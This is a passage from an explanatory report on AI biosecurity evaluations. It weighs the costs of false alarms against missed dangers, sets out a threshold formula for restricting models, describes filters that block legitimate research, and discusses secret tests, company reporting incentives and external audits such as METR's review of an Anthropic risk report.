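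Both sides have interests at stake. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes building evaluation tools as central to SecureBio's work, and the organisation's AI team tripled in size during 2025. Peppin and three of his co-authors worked at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which would have to pay for compulsory tests, although the other nine were at universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

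Part of the disagreement is about the relative cost of mistakes. Let F be the cost of restricting a harmless model and M the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. Restricting the model is the better choice when the probability of danger, p, is high enough:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should restrict any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. In the earlier example, that would include every model with a high score, and also a model with a low score on the saturated test. If missing a danger is only five times as bad, the cut-off is about 17%, so the developer would restrict a model that scored high on the good test (35%) but not one that scored high on the saturated test (12%).

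SecureBio emphasises the harm a missed catastrophe would do, which favours a low cut-off. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which suggests a low starting estimate of the risk. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but people could still differ about how much harm a mistake would do.

### What false alarms cost researchers

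False alarms matter because most people who ask a model about dangerous pathogens are presumably trying to treat, detect or understand them. If a developer received a million biology requests and 100 came from attackers, a filter that blocked 95% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Legitimate requests would make up more than 99% of those blocked.

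Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. It designed them to stop extended help with making a weapon, not to block single facts that are easy to find. The restrictions have since widened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of the same model, and the one for general use can't perform certain tasks in biology and other high-risk fields.

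The lost work could affect biological safety. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A developer could reduce the harm by giving vetted scientists a less restricted version of the model, but vetting takes time and would probably favour established laboratories over students and small institutes.

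These drawbacks strengthen Peppin and colleagues' case against permanent or sweeping restrictions based on a saturated benchmark. Their case is weaker against a narrow filter that a developer can loosen later, as Anthropic said it might do with Opus 4. A developer should need stronger evidence to halt development than to switch on a filter. Publishing an open model calls for more caution than either because it can't be undone.

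### Secret tests and private audits

The most realistic tests are often the hardest for outsiders to check. Developers have good reason to keep these tests private, because questions that closely match a dangerous task might help an attacker, and secrecy keeps the answers out of training data. But outsiders then can't tell whether the questions are difficult, whether the marking is fair or whether an attack requires the tested knowledge, so a low score reassures them only if they already trust the tester.

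Developers also withhold details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's planning trial. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* cites an earlier review, STREAM, which found that no company's model report fully met STREAM's standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

Private tests also make it hard to compare companies. In 2025, Ho and Berg noted that nobody could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable. One company might therefore release a model with few safeguards while another restricted a similar one, and outsiders would not know whether the models or the tests differed.

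An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can fix some of this. METR (2026) used non-public material to review part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim, and published its criticism. The review was not about biology, but an auditor of biological tests could work the same way. With the marking scheme and the participants' answers, the auditor could check group sizes, regrade a sample and find out how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's ability.

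Such audits depend on the developer's cooperation unless the law requires them. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results. A legal duty would stop companies from declining, but an evaluator chosen by the company might still hesitate to give a harsh verdict for fear of losing future work. If a government chose the auditor and gave it several companies' private tests, the auditor could run them all on each company's models and see whose tests were easiest to pass.

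Auditors can't compare scores with attacks that never happened, and because the field is small, they may share the test designers' assumptions. People from Nemesys Insights helped write the marking scheme for Reflection's study of Beam, the criteria for Amazon's study, and B3. They know the subject well, but if they have misjudged what an attacker needs, all three could contain the same error. An auditor from outside this group would be more likely to notice it.
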